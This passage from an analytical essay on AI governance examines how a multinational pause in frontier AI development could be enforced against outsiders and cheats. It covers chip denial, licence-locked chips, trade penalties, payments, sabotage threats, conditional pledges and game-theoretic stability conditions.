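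Anthropic did not match OpenAI's pause in August, but OpenAI quickly promised evaluators of its own to match Anthropic's, probably because evaluators cost much less than stopped training runs. Evaluators could still make later promises easier to believe, because a rival would no longer have to rely on a company's own account of what it had stopped.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that voluntary evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf objects that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply to join the company, and that evaluators paid equally well by the industry would depend on it. He draws a comparison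 to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges on METR, the evaluation group Amodei names as an example. Gyges considers METR too small and too close to the industry, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. The last objection is the hardest to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. Amodei partly accepts that objection, since he wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company.

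### The charge of self-interest

Critics have also questioned Anthropic's motives for calling for restraint. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused it of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it used safety rules to slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya criticized Amodei's September essay, which he read as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic and stopping open-source AI.

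The timing of the June essay added to the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but observes that he wasn't worried enough to delay the listing. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise any proposal that gets in its way.

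Other critics think Anthropic is moving too fast. On 18 November, The Next Web reported on a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the promise Anthropic dropped in February. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, as did some people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

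Amodei replies that the risk depends on who builds AI and how. He argues that a careful company at the front can set standards that others copy, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead to keep to its mission. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is some evidence for his argument, but much weaker evidence that rivals would copy something expensive.

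A proposal can be right even if it serves the company making it. A joint pause would preserve a leading company's advantage, but it would also stop work on that company's most valuable products. A sincere company and a cynical one could both offer to stop once everybody else does, so the offer alone doesn't show that a company is sincere. Anthropic's decision in February and OpenAI's pauses are better evidence than any essay, because they changed the companies' obligations or actions.

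## What can members do about outsiders and cheats?

Several AI leaders have said they would stop if everyone else did, but that offer doesn't make anyone else stop. The members of a pause would need ways to bring in outsiders and respond to cheats. A response is useful only if members would carry it out and it works before a rival gains a decisive lead. Responding could also provoke the rival into something worse.

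### Resuming development

Members can respond to both outsiders and cheats by restarting their own programmes, without anyone's help. The threat to restart stops being credible if a race looks more dangerous than letting the rival go ahead alone.

A limited restart might avoid this problem. In Gan's main example, a leader that is still ahead can keep its lead by matching the pace of the follower's own research, only about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Restarting at that pace would add less danger than a full race, so the rival has more reason to believe the threat. Gan's agreement game leaves this option out. A limited restart would fail if the cheat had already pulled ahead, and a rival that couldn't tell it from a full restart might speed up in response.

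Members can restart AI development faster if they have trained teams and tested plans. The same preparations would help a country that wanted to cheat, and inspectors would find it hard to tell which purpose they served.

### Denying chips and the machines that make them

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so a threat to deny chips is credible, but it is less clear how much denial achieves. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* points out that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. This shows that denial pushes a rival to build its own industry, but the controls may still be working, because making a phone chip is much easier than making millions of frontier AI chips. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits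 the controls with a major part of America's lead.

The larger problem is that an embargo works slowly, because a country can keep using the chips it already has. If the follower's computing power stopped growing on the day the leader paused, Gan's equations would give a catch-up time of about 15 months instead of 12. If members imposed the same embargo only after six months of secret cheating, it would add about one month. Chip denial can therefore slow an outsider, but it is a poor response to a cheat. Denying chip-making equipment takes even longer to work because existing factories keep running, but its effect may last longer.

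Denial would work much faster if chips needed a licence to run. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a signed licence. If a country claimed that some of its chips had gone missing, the licensing authority could refuse to renew their licences. This would work only on chips built with the licensing mechanism, and it would give great power to whoever signed the licences. A state that had secretly removed the licence requirement from its own chips could refuse to sign for everyone else's and shut them down. Letting a majority of members renew licences would prevent that, but a large enough group could still coerce the rest by threatening to withhold renewals.

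### Slowing a rival's research or its copying

A leader can gain time by slowing the follower's own research, for example with chip controls, or by slowing diffusion with better security against theft and distillation. Gan derives a rule for small cuts, in which cutting the follower's own research by 1 percent adds 1 percent of the lead to the catch-up time. Cutting diffusion by 1 percent adds 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead.

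With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10 percent cut in either diffusion or research adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. If the lead were four months, cutting diffusion would add 0.8 months and cutting research 0.4. With an eight-month lead, those figures would be reversed. Security therefore adds more time when the follower relies heavily on copying.

Gan also simulates larger changes, for a leader that pauses alone and does safety research:

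| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Longest pause that keeps the lead | Risk of catastrophe after that pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Own research is 25 percent slower | 13.5 months | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months | 15.2 months | 18% |

Slowing diffusion looks best in the simulation, but partly because the simulation cuts diffusion by twice as much as research speed. In the basic catch-up formula, a 25 percent cut in either adds about 1.8 months, and halving either adds about 4.4. The simulation also leaves out cost and feasibility, so its results show that both measures help, but not which one a government should pay for. It also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

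Better security works without anyone first detecting a violation. It is also less provocative, since a company that guards its own secrets takes nothing away from its rival. But it can't recover what has already leaked, and it can conflict with other parts of a pause. Inspectors need access to laboratories, and a follower that learns from the leader's safety research is much less dangerous. So companies would have to publish safety results while guarding the methods that make models more capable, and the two often overlap.

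### Trade penalties

The economist William Nordhaus made the formal case for penalising outsiders in a 2015 paper, *Climate Clubs*. In his model, members of a club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on everything they import from outsiders. A country joins if the tariffs would cost it more than the emission cuts would.

Nordhaus simulated 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no effective club survived. A tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region when the carbon price was $25 a tonne, but at $100 even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in all of them.

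An invented example shows why it is much harder to get countries to join a club with a high carbon price. Suppose a country sells $100 billion of goods a year to the club, so a 3 percent tariff costs it at most about $3 billion. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, it would cut 80 million tonnes of emissions. If the cost of each further tonne rises steadily from almost nothing to $25, the average is $12.50 and the total is $1 billion, so the country joins. At $100 a tonne, both the cuts and their average cost quadruple, to 320 million tonnes at $50 each, so joining would cost $16 billion, 16 times as much. Even a 10 percent tariff would cost the country at most about $10 billion, so it stays out.

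Members have a reason to impose the tariff themselves. A modest tariff can benefit a large importer, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. However, Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and wanted trade law changed to forbid it. An AI club could not assume the same. In 2025, China responded to economic pressure by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals.

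The stakes are also different. In Gan's payoff table, a country gains 0.7 by advancing while its rival pauses, so the penalty must exceed 0.7 to make it stop, which is over a quarter of the 2.5 it gets from a mutual pause. If sole control of AI were worth 10 instead of 4, and half control 5 instead of 2, the penalty would have to exceed 2.8. A tariff of a few percent usually costs a country a small fraction of its income. That might persuade a third country with little hope of winning the race, but not a government that expects to win.

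Amodei's June 2026 essay proposes something close to a club for AI. Democracies would coordinate their safety rules, share chips and chip-making equipment with each other, and deny both to adversaries. They would make membership as attractive as possible and make "the costs of remaining outside it clear". Less naturally aligned countries could join if they met the coalition's standards.

One of those standards is rejecting AI-powered repression, which is where Amodei's proposal departs from Nordhaus's. Under Nordhaus's plan, a country outside the club can escape the tariff by adopting the carbon price. China's government could not escape Amodei's penalties just by pausing, because it would also have to change how it governs. A penalty gives a country a reason to pause only if pausing ends the penalty. A club meant to enforce a pause would therefore have to admit any country that verifiably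 paused, including repressive ones. Democracies could reasonably refuse to admit such countries, but they would then lose much of their influence over whether China pauses.

### Paying countries to join

Members could also pay an outsider to stop. In Gan's table, a country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from a race. It could pay its rival the 0.7 the rival would give up by pausing and still get 1.8. The payment would have to come in instalments that stopped if the rival cheated, so it would depend on monitoring as much as a penalty would. Such payments might also encourage other countries to start AI programmes just to be paid to stop them.

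Sometimes the leader is the country that needs persuading. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a follower could offer concessions, and they use a model to calculate how large these would have to be. They set the value of an equal agreement at 1 for each side, and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Suppose winning is worth 1.5, a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader would otherwise win 80 percent of the time. Racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than an equal agreement, but only 0.27 to the follower. The follower could give up 0.08 to bring the leader in and still have 0.92.

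The concession has to be larger when winning is worth more. If winning is worth 2, the leader can expect 1.44 from a race, so it wants at least 0.44 more than an equal share of the agreement's benefits. The follower still does better by conceding this than by racing. But the two sides together get only 2 from the agreement, while a race gives them 0.9 times the value of winning. Once winning is worth more than about 2.2, no division of the benefits satisfies both.

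Chips and advanced models are valuable inducements, but the recipient could later use them for a breakout, and members can't take back knowledge they have shared. Medicines, investment or AI services from monitored data centres would be safer to offer.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that states can respond more harshly, by sabotaging a rival state's bid for dominance through AI. They might begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It advises governments to make clear what would provoke an attack and to build data centres away from cities.

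Sabotage could help where the threat to resume development fails. A country that considers a race too dangerous to join might still be willing to stop its rival. It could also act against an outsider that never signed the agreement, and a cyberattack might take effect faster than a restarted AI programme.

Gan's payoffs give a rough test of whether to sabotage a rival or restart development, which is worth 1.0. Suppose successful sabotage restores the pause, worth 2.5, while failed sabotage leaves the rival ahead, worth 0.6. If the rival never retaliated, sabotage would be the better choice whenever its chance of success exceeded 21 percent. If retaliation were expected to lower the payoff by 1, the chance of success would have to exceed 74 percent. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so each has reason to expect large losses from retaliation.

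Critics doubt that the threat could be as dependable as nuclear deterrence. They include Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr at RAND, and Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. A government knows when a nuclear weapon has hit it, but it may not know when a rival's AI project has become too dangerous to tolerate. It also cannot be confident that an attack would stop the project, because the developer may have copies of its models and spare computers elsewhere. If the attack only delayed the project, the government would have to strike again.

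Fear of sabotage may also drive development into hiding, which could make a pause harder to verify. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq's secret weapons programme grew. An AI developer that expected attacks would have reason to spread its chips among small, protected sites, which are the hardest for inspectors to find.

Aarne and Petrie treat such attacks mainly as a danger, because a country that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI might strike while it still can. They suggest an agreement could remove this motive by guaranteeing the balance of power, for example by keeping rivals' AI capabilities roughly equal. The leading country would have to give up much of its advantage, so it might prefer to promise only that it won't build weapons that threaten others. That promise would be hard to check, since nobody knows in advance which inventions would undermine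 a rival's nuclear deterrent.

### Can the United States slow China and ask it to stop?

Amodei now wants to use several of these measures while still seeking an agreement. In a post on 6 December 2026, quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause alone, but that he would support "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought the chances of such a pause were very low, especially of keeping it in place for long, "but we should try". This is more favourable to a pause than his November essay, in which he called one infeasible and undesirable. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thinks a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two.

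He considers a slowdown more realistic. Democracies would regulate the pace of their own AI companies. Export controls, action against distillation and better laboratory security would slow China enough to make this feasible. He also expects China to slow down a little on its own, because its ruling party sees AI as a political threat. The two sides would negotiate a few limits, such as incident hotlines and bans on the worst military uses.

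Chinese officials and researchers had already objected to this combination in September. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay that month "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei admits that pacing AI will eventually need China's cooperation but is openly trying to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Bauschard raises a related worry about how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

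Trump and Xi reached their November agreement on military AI just after Washington had tightened its chip controls, which is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, that pressure prevents any agreement. But that agreement required neither side to slow down, so it is weak evidence about whether China would accept a pause under pressure. Wagman argues that an agreement with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes would not need trust.

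A better version of the objection is that China would gain less by pausing if the United States meant to keep its chip controls whatever China did. The United States could promise to relax those controls in return for verified compliance, but more chips would let China catch up faster if it later cheated, leaving less time to respond. It could instead offer relief from other trade restrictions, or supply chips that inspectors can monitor. Amodei's outline, as quoted, doesn't include such an offer.

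### Pledges that wait for others

A country that fears pausing alone can promise to pause only once enough others have made the same promise. Until then, signing doesn't restrict its AI development. No country has to pause first, which may be most of what rivals need in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would still be tempted to cheat once the pause begins.

Requiring every country to sign before a treaty takes effect works only if the signers would insist on that condition. In Barrett's example of ten countries, each country that shows restraint loses 2.5 but provides a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. Suppose all ten must sign and one refuses. The other nine could still get 6.5 each by keeping to the treaty among themselves, and the holdout would get 9. The holdout can expect them to drop the condition, so it has no reason to sign.

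Rivalry makes the condition more believable. If a holdout's lead would leave each member 7 worse off, as in the earlier variation on this example, the other nine would rather have no treaty than go ahead without the holdout. The holdout would then gain nothing by refusing. Conditional pledges may therefore suit AI better than climate change, because members would be worse off pausing while a strong rival continues than not pausing at all.

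If a pause takes effect only after certain countries join, the agreement has to name the right ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, which gives each of them a veto, and several have not ratified. A pause would need the signatures of the few states able to reach the frontier soon, but if it required every country with a data centre to sign, it would probably never take effect.

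Conditional offers from AI companies, such as Anthropic's, are looser than this, because nobody has settled what would count as verification. Two companies could make the same offer and both keep working because neither company's condition had been met.

### Small steps

Rivals can also divide a pause into stages, so that neither risks much at once. Suppose they split the pause in Gan's table into ten equal stages. A country that cheats in the first stage gains 0.07 but loses 1.35 from the other nine if its rival notices and stops cooperating. A country that cheats in the last stage also gains 0.07 but has no later stages to lose. Its rival can foresee this and may cheat one stage earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, so cooperation could fail from the start. To avoid this, the series of stages should have no fixed end.

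This also assumes that a small violation brings only a small advantage. If one secret training run could be decisive, any step that allowed it would carry a large risk.

Anthropic has announced a 14-day wait before it uses new models to help build their successors, according to The Express Tribune. A rival could copy this first step with little sacrifice, though outsiders would need access to company records to check it. As another possible first step, the Australian Institute of International Affairs recommends measures that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as human control over lethal force and direct crisis lines, and expects them to build a limited record of cooperation. These measures are worth having, but a state that keeps a promise because doing so is useful anyway gives its rivals little evidence of whether it would keep one that required a large sacrifice.

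### Automatic release

An agreement can also free its members from their limits when a rival exceeds them, as the escalator clauses in the naval treaties did. Members would agree beforehand on what evidence triggers the release and what each may then do. Otherwise, they could spend weeks or months arguing while the cheat pulled ahead. The clause would also reassure a government that worried about being held to a pause its rival had abandoned.

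A clause that freed members to race without limits would be dangerous if the alarm turned out to be false. A safer clause would let members match the violation and no more. If inspectors found a forbidden training run, the other members could carry out runs of the same size while the investigation continued. Such a clause would allow members to respond but wouldn't oblige them to. The United States, for example, was legally free to resume nuclear testing after 1998 but didn't.

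### Which agreement leaves the first cheat the smallest head start?

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that would use their proposed chips. In a verification-based agreement, the chips report what they are doing but don't block any of it. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips don't run forbidden work, and changing the rules requires signatures from all or most of the members.

Aarne and Petrie argue that reporting alone would probably make an agreement more stable than locking chips would. If a country breaks an agreement that relies on reporting, the others can see it and immediately do the same. If a country finds a way around the locks on its chips, its rivals are still bound by theirs until they find a way out too, so the first cheat could build a much larger lead.

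Their model makes the importance of the head start precise. Write U for the value of winning the race, D for the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q for the chance that the first country to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. An equal agreement is worth 1, so defecting doesn't pay if

U × (1 − D) × q < 1

The condition gives these upper limits on q:

| Value of winning (U) | 10% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance | 30% chance |
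|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 83% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 63% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 42% | 48% |

Aarne and Petrie favour the assumptions behind the 74 percent in the first row, and think quick detection would keep a defector's chance of winning below that level. (Their main text uses 75 percent, which just fails their own condition.) The result depends heavily on the value of winning. A defector needs only a 56 percent chance of winning if that value is 2, and if it is 3, evenly matched rivals would rather race than cooperate, even with no head start.

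The paper's appendix also gives the wrong threshold for stable cooperation. According to the appendix, cooperation is stable, however large the head start, if the chance of catastrophe is above 1/U, where U is the value of winning. The correct threshold is 1 − 1/U. When U is 1.5, for example, the threshold is 33 percent rather than 67. The correction makes agreements look more stable when U is below 2 and less stable when it is above 2.

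The model also makes agreements look too stable by assuming that defeat by a rival is no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 percent limit would fall to about 68 percent.

The comparison between the two agreements also leaves out how likely a cheat is to get past the locks. Suppose a successful cheat would have a 90 percent chance of winning the race, so success is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.215. Suppose also that the others would notice a failed attempt and start an even race, worth 0.675. Trying to cheat is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60 percent. Good locks could therefore deter cheating even though a successful cheat would gain a very large lead.

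If failed attempts to tamper with locked chips go unnoticed, the argument for reporting alone is much stronger. A country could test attacks on a few chips in a secret laboratory, lose nothing when they failed, and try again until one worked. Locked chips are therefore a safer basis for an agreement only if inspectors can detect tampering before it succeeds.

Reporting alone also has a weakness, because it gives quick warning only about chips that contain the device. A cheat using unregistered chips could work for months before anyone noticed. When the others noticed, they would have large stocks of unlocked chips ready for a race, which Aarne and Petrie warn could be very rapid and dangerous. That danger discourages a cautious government from defecting first, but if a government defected anyway, its rivals would have little time to contain the damage.
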